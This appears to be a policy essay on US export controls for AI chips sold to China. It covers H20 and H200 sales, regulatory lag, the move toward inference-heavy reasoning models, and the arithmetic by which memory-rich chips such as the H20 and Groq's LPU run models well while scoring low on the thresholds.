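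The first sizeable deliveries came in August, eight months after Trump's announcement. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cited the Financial Times. The two deliveries together made up a little over 2% of the number BIS had approved by May. Every purchase needed permission from China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, and Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland.

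Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting shipment to the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in the summer that they could buy limited numbers for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference.

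Scarcity raised prices. By late October, a seller in mainland China was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China of the H200 and other Hopper-generation chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, which fits the reports of several buyers with around 10,000 each. At that price, Nvidia cannot have counted most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong as sales that quarter.

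On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The reason may have been the remote-access rule BIS had announced two days earlier, but Beijing's restrictions are at least as likely.

### Where the time went

Regulatory lag is the time between a change in technology or market behaviour and the rule that responds to it. Some of that time passes before officials notice a gap, some while they agree on a fix, and some before the fix takes effect. The public record allows a rough division for four gaps:

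| Gap in the rules | Noticing it | Agreeing on a fix | Bringing it into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chips with slower links (A800, H800) | 1 month | 11 months | 6 days for Nvidia, 1 month for others |
| Slower chips with fast memory and links (H20) | Under 1 month | 17 months | None |
| HBM sold separately | About 17 months | About 9 months | 4 weeks |
| Chinese companies using chips over a network | 12 months at most | 37 months | 4 days |

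The "noticing" column measures the time from the rule that left the gap to the first public evidence that someone had spotted it. Officials may well have known earlier. For HBM, the period ends when the government began signaling that controls were coming.

In three of the four cases, officials took much less time to notice the problem than to agree on a response. Nvidia announced the A800, and SemiAnalysis published the H20's specifications before most customers could buy one, so better monitoring would have saved BIS very little time with either chip.

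Remote access is the clearest example. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised concerns about it in its October 2023 rule and asked for public comments on how to address them. It then took more than three years to issue controls that it meant to enforce. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) nevertheless presents the rule as a response to rapid advances in cloud computing.

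Officials probably spent some of the time counted under "agreeing" deciding whether there was a problem. According to CSIS, one aim of the Biden-era controls was to limit the damage to American companies by letting them keep selling less advanced products to China. The H20 could pass for one of those products, at least by its computing speed, so officials may have been content to let Nvidia sell it for part of those 17 months.

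The US government also had to consider its allies when restricting HBM, because South Korean companies made most of it. Raimondo said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China could not buy restricted products from Japan, South Korea or Europe instead. Consulting allies takes months, and news of the planned controls gets out during that time.

Bringing a fix into force took less time than any other step, with one exception. For companies other than Nvidia, the fix for the H800 and A800 took about as long to come into force as it had taken to notice those chips. Even a short delay can do harm. Chinese buyers reportedly acquired more HBM in the four weeks before the restrictions applied than in the previous nine months.

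### Does a revision take about a year?

If we count every step in the first table, the average gap between steps is about six months, and only two of the eight gaps lasted a year or more. By that count, exporters could reasonably complain that the rules changed too often.

The average makes tightening look more frequent than it was, because it includes decisions to loosen or abandon controls. The main published rules that tightened the controls and stayed in force came in October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and November 2026, with gaps of 12 months, 13½ months and nearly two years. "About a year" describes the Biden administration's revisions well but understates the gap that followed.

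BIS has not updated the TPP and performance-density limits for finished chips since October 2023, and Nvidia is still designing products to fit them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of those orders, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). That would still be 150,000 to 300,000 cards.

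In 2025 the government showed it could change the rules quickly. It restricted the H20 in April and allowed sales again in July, though the chip had not changed. It dropped the AI Diffusion Rule before most of its requirements applied, and it opened sales of the H200 to China after treating the chip as too powerful to sell there for more than two years. In November, during trade talks, BIS suspended for a year a rule it had issued only six weeks earlier, which would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms.

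## What changed in AI development between revisions?

When BIS wrote its first chip thresholds in 2022, AI companies were improving their models mainly through larger training runs. By November 2026, when BIS issued its latest rule, they were also getting better results by running models for longer, both to answer questions and to produce data for further training. BIS's thresholds for finished chips, unchanged since October 2023, were still based on computing speed.

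### One very large training run

Developers build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in stages. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Researchers had found that prediction errors fall in a regular way as developers add data and computation. These "scaling laws" let a company estimate how good a model would be before paying to train it.

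Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that nearly every major AI regulation, including the US chip controls, came to rely on capability coming from huge training runs. As long as that held, governments could watch the few companies able to attempt such a run and restrict the chips they needed. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set its main threshold at 10²⁶ training operations.

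A run of that size would occupy 30,000 linked H100s for a little over three months if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. Somala writes in *Ban the H20*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that training keeps chips at 30% to 50% of top speed. Finishing the run in the same time with H20s, also at 40%, would take about 200,000 of them. A limit on computing speed therefore made sense for a government worried about pretraining.

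By late 2024, pretraining seemed to be yielding smaller gains. Caputo cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large runs. He also cites researchers who blamed a shortage of good text, but this is hard to reconcile with his figures, since leading models used about 15 trillion tokens out of an estimated world stock of 300 trillion. Caputo acknowledges that people in the field disagreed about whether pretraining had reached its limit.

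### More computation per answer

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, eleven months after BIS announced the revised thresholds. It was a reasoning model, meaning it wrote out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI reported that o1's scores rose with more training and with more time spent on each question.

A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates, whether or not the user sees that token. If it generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it does about 21 times as much computation as it would for the answer alone.

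That shifts the balance between training and inference. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as writing one. Pretraining a model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computation as having it write 45 trillion. That is enough for 90 billion answers of 500 tokens, but only about 4.3 billion if each answer comes with 10,000 tokens of working. (These rough figures leave out the work of reading users' questions.)

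*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiled 21,024 posted prices for AI services and adjusted them for model quality. The quality-adjusted price of inference roughly halved each year, but the cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than tokens became cheaper.

### Training that depends on running the model

Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Because the attempts serve as training data, the developer has to run the model in order to train it.

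OpenAI kept most details of o1's training secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method and its model's parameters when it released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked examples. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on H800s, the chips Nvidia designed to fall outside the 2022 rule.

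Writing the attempts is inference, and it accounts for a quarter of the operations in this kind of training (two of every eight) if the developer trains once on every attempt. It takes up more than a quarter of the chips' time because they spend much of that stage waiting for data from memory. Somala puts the chips' utilisation at about 10% when writing tokens and 30% to 50% when training, which means they would spend 50% to 63% of their time on inference. That share would be lower if the developer ran many attempts at once, which can raise utilisation above 10%, and higher if it discarded poor attempts.

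Somala describes another loop, in which reasoning models write solutions that developers use to train the next base model. Here too, extra inference capacity helps produce a better model.

This makes it hard to say how AI companies divide their computing between training and inference. The leading laboratories do not publish the split, and a company could reasonably count the attempts under either heading. Amazon's 90% estimate for inference predates reasoning models. Total spending is easier to estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates in its *Data Insights* series that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure doesn't show how much went to each use.

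### Agents

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after each answer, an agent can keep calling its model for hours, adding the result of each step to what the model reads next. SemiAnalysis found that these sessions need a different kind of chip benchmark, because older tests used single exchanges of fixed length.

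AI companies also use agents for their own research. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, was doubling roughly every month. This growth is recent and can't continue at that rate for long. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a heavily redacted study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, the chips that run agents also help to produce better models.

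AI progress sped up at about the time these methods spread. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capability index, found that the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. The acceleration began five months before OpenAI released o1, so o1 cannot have started it, although laboratories may have used similar methods earlier. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI cautioned that the measures showing a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, and that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

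### Growth over a twelve-month cycle

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. The table shows this yearly growth factor for several measures, starting with the fastest.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software task that AI can complete | 3.6 months | 10× |
| World capacity to run agents | About 5½ months | 4.6× |
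| Computing speed of the same stock of chips, at 8 bits | About 8½ months | 2.6× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Speed of an Nvidia data-centre chip, at 16 bits | About 17 months | 1.6× |
| Memory bandwidth of an Nvidia data-centre chip | About 40 months | 1.2× |

The figure for agents covers the year to mid-2026 and comes from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Jason Li of Epoch AI. Li combined data on all AI chips sold to date with an index of how well each type runs models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains the index, which includes memory and communication between chips as well as computing speed. Newer chips account for most of the difference between 4.6 and 2.6. Epoch AI expects the pace of growth to slow.

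New AI computing capacity has doubled every nine months since 2024, according to You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Sales grew faster in 2023, about sixfold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They also see signs of a further slowdown, but it may only be a lull between chip generations. The total stock of computing power grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to Epoch AI's data to January 2026.

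The two slowest rates come from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which covers chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025.

The fastest trend, in METR's "time horizons", needs the most caution. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the longest horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026. Those two figures imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, or growth of about seven times a year, though METR changed its tasks in between.

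The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

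A tenfold longer time horizon also does not mean a tenfold better model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The tasks may also be tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

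### What a year's delay does to a chip threshold

A chip's TPP does not change as AI models improve, so a TPP limit of 4,800 still covers the same chips a year later. The top row does not show that a threshold becomes ten times too loose in a year, because BIS does not set its thresholds in hours of work.

A fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the best chips as they improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's best controlled chip had 23.6 times the performance of its best uncontrolled one. The looser policy on the H200 could cut that gap to 3.54 times. These ratios almost exactly match the TPP of Nvidia's B300, about 56,000, divided by that of the H20 and the H200, respectively. The limit of 4,800 was 96% of the A100's TPP in 2022 and less than 9% of the B300's by 2025.

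Buyers can do more with a permitted chip as the year goes on. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Zhu's index fell far more slowly, by a factor of about two, so the estimated pace depends heavily on the method. Some of the decline comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, and the rest comes from better models and software, which also make the chips a company already owns more useful. BIS could judge a chip harmless, leave its limits unchanged, and find a year later that the same chip runs much better models.

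The best evidence that TPP is a flawed measure is that capacity to run agents, by Li's index, grew 4.6-fold while computing speed grew 2.6-fold. A rule based on TPP largely misses that extra growth. But the extra growth came mostly from newer chips that China can't buy without a licence, and Bogaart and colleagues report that only about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to China. The worldwide figures therefore don't show that China gained much from what TPP misses.

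The government also responded to reasoning models in less than a year. Its letter restricting the H20 came in April 2025, seven months after o1 and less than three months after R1. The government reversed that restriction in July, and a faster revision cycle would not have prevented the reversal.

### Why training still matters

Large training runs also still matter. Reasoning models and agents start from a pretrained model, and reinforcement learning is a form of training. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold in Biden's order. Even Somala, who wants tighter controls on inference hardware, notes that automated researchers would need training computation to run the experiments they propose.

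Supporters of the existing controls can also argue that limits on chips work whichever way AI develops. A Chinese company that cannot buy an H100 cannot use it for training or inference. If each answer takes more computation, a limited stock of chips serves fewer users, and a company that assigns more chips to its agents has fewer left for its next training run. On this view, the shift towards inference makes the controls more important.

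That argument is convincing for the H100, which exceeds the limits whatever the buyer wants it for, but much weaker for the H20, which suits inference better than training. The thresholds allowed China to buy the H20 in large numbers just as demand for inference was starting to grow rapidly.

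## Why can a chip that is poor for training be good for running models?

To answer a question, a chip running a language model first processes the prompt, which depends mainly on computing speed, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Training is like processing an enormous prompt, so it also depends mainly on computing speed. A chip with a slow processor and fast memory, such as Nvidia's H20, is therefore a poor choice for training but can generate tokens faster than an H100.

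### Processing a prompt and generating an answer

The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process all its tokens in parallel. It moves each of the model's parameters from memory to the processor once and uses it for every token. With a 10,000-token prompt, that means 10,000 uses per transfer, so the processor is the bottleneck. Training works the same way because the developer already has the text.

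A model generates an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A large model is far too big to fit inside the processor, so the chip has to fetch all the parameters from memory again for every new token. It does two operations with each parameter and then waits for more data.

Engineers compare these jobs by their arithmetic intensity:

**Arithmetic intensity = operations performed ÷ bytes moved from memory**

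With parameters stored at 8 bits, or one byte, each, generating a token for one user takes about 2 operations per byte moved from memory, while processing a 10,000-token prompt takes about 20,000. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations and move 3.35 trillion bytes each second, or about 590 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits its speed on jobs that need fewer operations per byte than that, and computing speed is the limit on the rest. The H20's threshold is only 74 operations per byte.

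A company running a model can raise the intensity by batching, which means generating tokens for many conversations at once. The chip then fetches each parameter once and uses it for every conversation in the batch. With 100 conversations, the intensity is about 200, which is more than the H20's processor can keep up with but leaves the H100's processor mostly idle.

The chip also has to fetch the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), which stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that the chip doesn't have to calculate them again. It has to read the whole cache to generate each new token, and batching doesn't help because each conversation has its own cache. Somala notes that in very long conversations, the cache can take up more memory than the model.

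### The H100 and the H20 compared

Take a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits. It occupies 70 gigabytes, so it fits on an H100, which has 80, or an H20, which has 96. If we ignore the KV cache, the speed limit for a single conversation is easy to work out:

**Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters**

That gives about 48 tokens a second on the H100 (3,350 ÷ 70) and 57 on the H20 (4,000 ÷ 70).

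But the H20 is much slower than the H100 at processing the prompt. Processing 10,000 tokens takes about 1,400 trillion operations (2 × 70 billion × 10,000). This takes the H100 0.7 seconds and the H20, at 296 trillion operations a second, 4.7 seconds.

The H20 therefore starts its answer four seconds later than the H100, then gains about 3.4 milliseconds with each token and overtakes it after roughly 1,200 tokens. The H100 finishes a 500-token answer first, in about 11 seconds compared with 13½ for the H20. When a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens, the H20 takes three minutes and the H100 three and a half. The shift to reasoning models made the H20 more useful, even though the chip did not change, because those models write longer answers.

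Batching favours the H100. The table shows how many tokens a second each chip could generate in total, still ignoring the KV cache.

| Simultaneous conversations | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 10 | 480 | 570 |
| 44 | 2,110 | 2,110 |
| 100 | 4,790 | 2,110 |
| 300 | 14,140 | 2,110 |

The H20's processor is fully occupied at about 37 simultaneous conversations, and adding more doesn't increase its output. The H100 matches the H20 at about 44 conversations, and its output keeps rising until about 295, when it generates almost seven times as many tokens as the H20. A company that wants cheap tokens will run batches as large as it can, so the H20's lead with smaller batches matters most where users pay for quick answers.

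### What the calculation ignores

The most important omission is the KV cache, in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B stores 163,840 numbers for every token. At 8 bits, a 10,000-token conversation needs about 1.6 gigabytes. Once the parameters are loaded, the H100 has room for six such conversations and the H20 for fifteen, both well below 44. With their memory full, the H20 would generate about 630 tokens a second and the H100 about 250, so for long conversations on a single chip, the H20's lead is much larger than in the simple calculation.

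Most of that extra lead arises because a 70-gigabyte model nearly fills a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If eight linked chips share one copy of the model, both types have plenty of room for conversations and, by the same arithmetic, generate tokens at about the same rate.

The calculation also assumes that chips reach their theoretical speeds and lose no time communicating, which never happens. Software changes the comparison too, in both directions:

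- **Smaller caches:** Somala reports that DeepSeek's "multi-head latent attention" cut the KV cache by over 90%. More conversations then fit in memory, which helps chips with fast processors.
- **Mixture-of-experts models:** These use only some of their parameters for each token. Conversations in a batch often need different parameters, so each trip from memory serves fewer of them. This helps chips with fast memory.
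- **Speculative decoding:** A small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, put the usual gain at 1.5 to 2 tokens per step. Both chips get faster, but the checking uses up the H20's limited computing speed sooner.

### Reported speeds

Somala reports that the H20 generates up to 20% more tokens a second than the H100 at small batch sizes, with 25% less delay between tokens. He doesn't say how anyone tested this. The first figure almost exactly matches the H20's 19% advantage in memory bandwidth, so it may have been calculated rather than measured. The second is harder to explain, because a 25% shorter delay would mean a third more tokens a second, which is more than bandwidth alone can account for.

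IFP, a Washington think tank, also said the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, but it left out the condition about batch size. That makes the claim too broad, because the H20 is much slower at processing prompts and, with short conversations in large batches, is also slower at generating tokens.

The same reasoning applies to older chips. Nvidia's A100 has 32% of the H100's computing speed but 61% of its memory bandwidth. That fits Somala's estimate that a chip one generation old might deliver 60–70% of the current generation's inference performance. The A800s that Chinese companies bought before October 2023 are therefore losing value more slowly for inference than for training.

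### A chip built to generate tokens

Some companies design chips for inference from the start. One was the start-up Groq. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed its technology and hired most of its staff. Reports of the price range from $14 billion to $20 billion.

In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Groq 3 language processing unit (LPU). It keeps parameters in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the same piece of silicon as the processor, and has no HBM. Nvidia lists 500 megabytes of SRAM per chip with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second, about 45 times the H100's memory bandwidth.

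SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so each LPU has little of it. Our 70-gigabyte model would need at least 140 LPUs just to hold its parameters. Nvidia's rack of 256 has 128 gigabytes of SRAM, less than the memory of a single H200. Customers pay for the speed of LPUs, but Patel and colleagues consider them uneconomic on their own for serving large numbers of users, because the parameters leave little space for KV caches.

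Nvidia reported in August 2026 that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured 3,431 tokens a second on the Groq 3 LPX system. The test used Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, with 100,000 tokens of context, and Nvidia ran the system in its own data centre. Nvidia says today's popular coding agents get about 60 tokens a second, though they use different and often larger models. The racks were in full production by August, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*.

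### How the export rules would score it

The LPU performs 1,200 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026). Its TPP is therefore 9,600 (1,200 × 8), twice the top-tier limit, so Nvidia would need a licence to sell it to China. But its TPP is only 61% of the H100's, even though it generates tokens far faster.

The bandwidth limit in the January 2026 rule does not cover the LPU's main strength, its 150,000 GB/s of SRAM bandwidth. That is about 23 times the 6,500 GB/s limit, but the Bureau of Industry and Security counts only DRAM bandwidth. The rack also contains ordinary DRAM, but Patel and colleagues explain that the LPUs reach it through separate chips, with a link of 100 gigabits a second (about 12.5 GB/s) from each LPU. The LPU therefore has almost no bandwidth as the rule measures it.

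The LPU thus passes both numerical tests for case-by-case review. It also needs no HBM, and Samsung makes it, so it uses no capacity at TSMC. Nvidia might therefore find it easier to show that exporting LPUs would not delay American orders for its GPUs.

The cutoff date is a bigger obstacle for Nvidia's LPU. Chips had to be on sale in the United States by 13 January 2026, according to a note by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), and Nvidia announced the LPU two months later. But BIS stated this condition only in its summary of the rule, not in the amended regulations, so it is somewhat unclear how binding it is.

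The April 2025 letter on the H20 is another obstacle, because it also covers Nvidia chips whose links reach the H20's 900 GB/s, and the LPU's links run at 2,500 GB/s. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed reports that Intel had told customers about similar limits: 1,400 GB/s for DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s for links, or 1,700 GB/s combined. The LPU would exceed the link limit but not the DRAM limit, which is odd because BIS dropped link speed from its published thresholds in 2023.

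A designer could also get the LPU under the published thresholds without slowing it much for a single user. At two operations per byte, the processor needs to perform 300 trillion operations a second to keep up with data arriving at 150 terabytes a second. That is a TPP of 2,400, exactly where the lower tier begins. A version with slightly less than a quarter of the LPU's computing speed would fall outside both tiers, provided its die was larger than about 750 square millimetres. Patel and colleagues describe the existing die as close to the maximum size. The slower version would be worse at handling several conversations together, and the 2025 letter would still cover its links.

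### The disputed reports about China

In March 2026, two sources told Reuters that Nvidia was preparing Groq chips for the Chinese market, according to The Standard's *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market* (2026). One said the chips were not downgraded, could work with other systems and should be available in May. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the story "totally false", according to an update in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq inferencing* (2026).

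The story resurfaced on 20 August, when Liu's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* cited two Nvidia employees who said that the company planned small shipments by the end of the year and that several Chinese customers had placed orders. Nvidia had designed the LPU to work with its Vera Rubin GPUs, which it cannot sell in China, but had reportedly rewritten the software so that LPUs could work with processors available there.

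Nvidia denied this too, saying it had no LPU sales in China "today" and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia denies report it is rolling out China AI chip by year-end* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* noted that this denial was narrower than Huang's in March. Nvidia's wording leaves room for later sales of the ordinary LPU with different software, which is roughly what the employees had described.

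The employees reportedly said that the silicon was unchanged because it already complied with US export rules, which is hard to reconcile with a TPP of 9,600. They may have meant that Nvidia could get a licence, or they may have been wrong. Beijing might also have refused the imports, as it had with other Nvidia chips. The reports are not enough to show that Nvidia was about to ship LPUs to China, but the denials don't rule it out.

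### Dividing the work between chips

The reported software change matters because a company can use a different chip for each stage of inference. One chip can process the prompt and send the KV cache to another, which generates the answer.

Nvidia supports this arrangement for its GPUs and LPUs, along with two others. In one, the LPUs run the small drafting model in speculative decoding. In the other, the two types of chip share the work on every token, with the GPUs handling the KV cache and the LPUs handling the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a model's parameters. These layers stay the same size however long a conversation gets, so they suit a chip with a small, fixed memory. But StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) counts about 669 billion parameters in the feed-forward layers of DeepSeek's R1, which would fill more than 1,300 LPUs at 8 bits per parameter.

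Nvidia has also designed a chip for the opposite job. The Rubin CPX, intended for processing prompts, performs 20,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits but has a memory bandwidth of only 2 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*. SemiAnalysis argues that expensive HBM is wasted on prompts. The CPX has a TPP of 80,000, far above any of the limits, with less memory bandwidth than an A100. (StorageReview believes the LPU racks have since taken its place in Nvidia's plans.)

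Specialisation makes it harder to judge a chip by its own specifications. A limit on computing speed can miss a chip that generates tokens well, and a limit on memory bandwidth can miss one that processes prompts well. A rule that restricts any chip over either limit will catch most specialised chips, but it still assesses each chip as if it worked alone.

Older chips show how much that can leave out. Suppose a Chinese company runs our 70-billion-parameter model on H800s bought in 2023 and H20s bought later, and each request has a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. By the same arithmetic as before, with the KV cache included:

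- Two H20s, each doing both stages, could handle about 22 requests a minute. They would spend most of their time on prompts.
- Two H800s could handle about 40. They would process prompts quickly but have room for only about five conversations each.
- One H800 processing prompts and one H20 generating answers could handle about 75.

For each request, the H800 would have to send the H20 about 1.6 gigabytes of cache, which would take about 0.03 seconds over a 400-gigabit network link. Real systems would fall short of all three figures, and larger groups of chips would narrow the differences. Even so, the H20 is worth more to a company that already owns H800s than BIS can tell from the chip's datasheet.

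## Should chips for running models be controlled as strictly as chips for training?

The American debate over this question has mostly been about two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200. The H20 is a good test case because it trains models slowly but runs them fast. The H200 does both well and exceeds the limits on computing speed, so a good reason to keep it from China is not necessarily a reason to control chips that are only good at inference. People on both sides tend to use the same arguments for both chips.

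Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes three policies that have come out of the dispute: ban all such chips, keep the existing thresholds, or allow sales on a sliding scale of performance.

### Where the harm would come from

Anyone can download a published model for free, but they still need chips to run it. That applies to a hacking unit using a model to attack thousands of networks at once, an army using one to analyse drone footage, or a company replacing clerical work with agents.

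The main advocate of control in Congress is the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, objected in July 2025 when the government allowed H20 sales again. Officials had been comparing the H20 with better American chips, but Moolenaar wanted them to compare it with chips China could make in quantity. He thought that by that standard the H20 "far surpasses China's indigenous capability".

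In August the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) warned that China could sell military AI such as drone swarms to countries like Iran, but it cited no evidence of such a sale. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The White House's top technology adviser defended the sales in testimony.

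Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* objects to the military argument on the grounds that the Chinese army does not need mass-produced chips and could use processors that China makes only in small numbers.

The case for controlling inference chips is stronger for uses that need many chips than for any particular weapon. A thousand H20s running a 70-billion-parameter model could keep about 15,000 long conversations going at once. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in April 2025 that China already had about a million H20s, so a ban on further sales could hardly deny the army a thousand. But it could limit how much AI the whole Chinese economy runs, or how large a cyber campaign grows.

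### Inference chips that help to train models

Reinforcement learning has weakened the distinction between training chips and inference chips, because developers now run a model many times to train it. Somala thinks chip controls take one to two years to have their full effect, since buyers keep using the chips they already own. He thinks the delay is longer for inference because older chips stay useful for it. If so, the government should restrict inference hardware before it becomes decisive.

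Somala accepts that a ban would not stop China's inference capacity from growing, because China would still have older Nvidia chips and Chinese-made ones. He suggests that a 30-fold advantage in efficiency could let China run twice as much inference as the United States with a fifteenth of the hardware. But that advantage is unlikely to last, because DeepSeek published its methods and American developers can copy them.

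IFP also argues that buyers can link chips sold for inference into large training clusters. BIS already has a rule against some of this. Exporters need a licence to supply even fairly weak chips if they know that the chips will go into a "supercomputer" in China. The regulations define this as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and can perform at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.)

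IFP calculated that a cluster of about 2,700 H20s would reach the limit. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth, or roughly 1.3 million chips. To stay within the rule, the companies would have had to divide the chips among nearly 500 clusters, which IFP considered unlikely because large clusters are more efficient.

It also thought that two Chinese companies had probably broken the rule already:

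- **Tencent:** The company's published instructions for its Hunyuan-Large model mention H20s. IFP estimated that 2,700 H20s would have needed four to nine months to train the model, so Tencent had probably used more.
- **DeepSeek:** The company said it trained V3, a model of similar size, in under two months on 2,048 H800s. IFP judged that this cluster was probably over the limit too.

Both inferences are weaker than they look. IFP notes that Tencent's instructions cover only fine-tuning, a later and usually much smaller stage of training. The supercomputer limit is also uncertain. The House Select Committee on the CCP, citing IFP, repeated the claim about Tencent but gave a different limit of about 4,550 H20s.

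The two figures appear to differ because they use different number formats. IFP used the H20's speed in TF32, an Nvidia format that uses only 19 bits of each number when multiplying. That speed is 74 trillion operations a second. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the H20 performs 44 trillion operations a second, which gives the committee's figure. The definition says "single-precision (32-bit)" and does not mention TF32, so the committee's reading seems closer to the text.

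On that reading, Tencent could have trained Hunyuan-Large in about five months without exceeding the limit, if its chips ran at 40% of top speed. DeepSeek's cluster would have had a speed of about 137 petaflops, well under 200, but more than 1,000 in TF32. Whether it counted as a supercomputer may therefore depend on which format BIS means.

IFP could make its broader point without showing a breach, because the chips on order would have filled six clusters of 200,000 chips each, and each cluster could have finished a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a few months. Shortly after IFP published its essay, Nvidia disclosed that the government had cited the supercomputer restrictions when it stopped H20 sales.

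### Chips for China and chips for American buyers

Another argument for control is that a chip made for China may mean one fewer for an American customer, because Nvidia's suppliers cannot meet demand. This argument applies however China uses the chips. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) tried to measure this trade-off for the H200.

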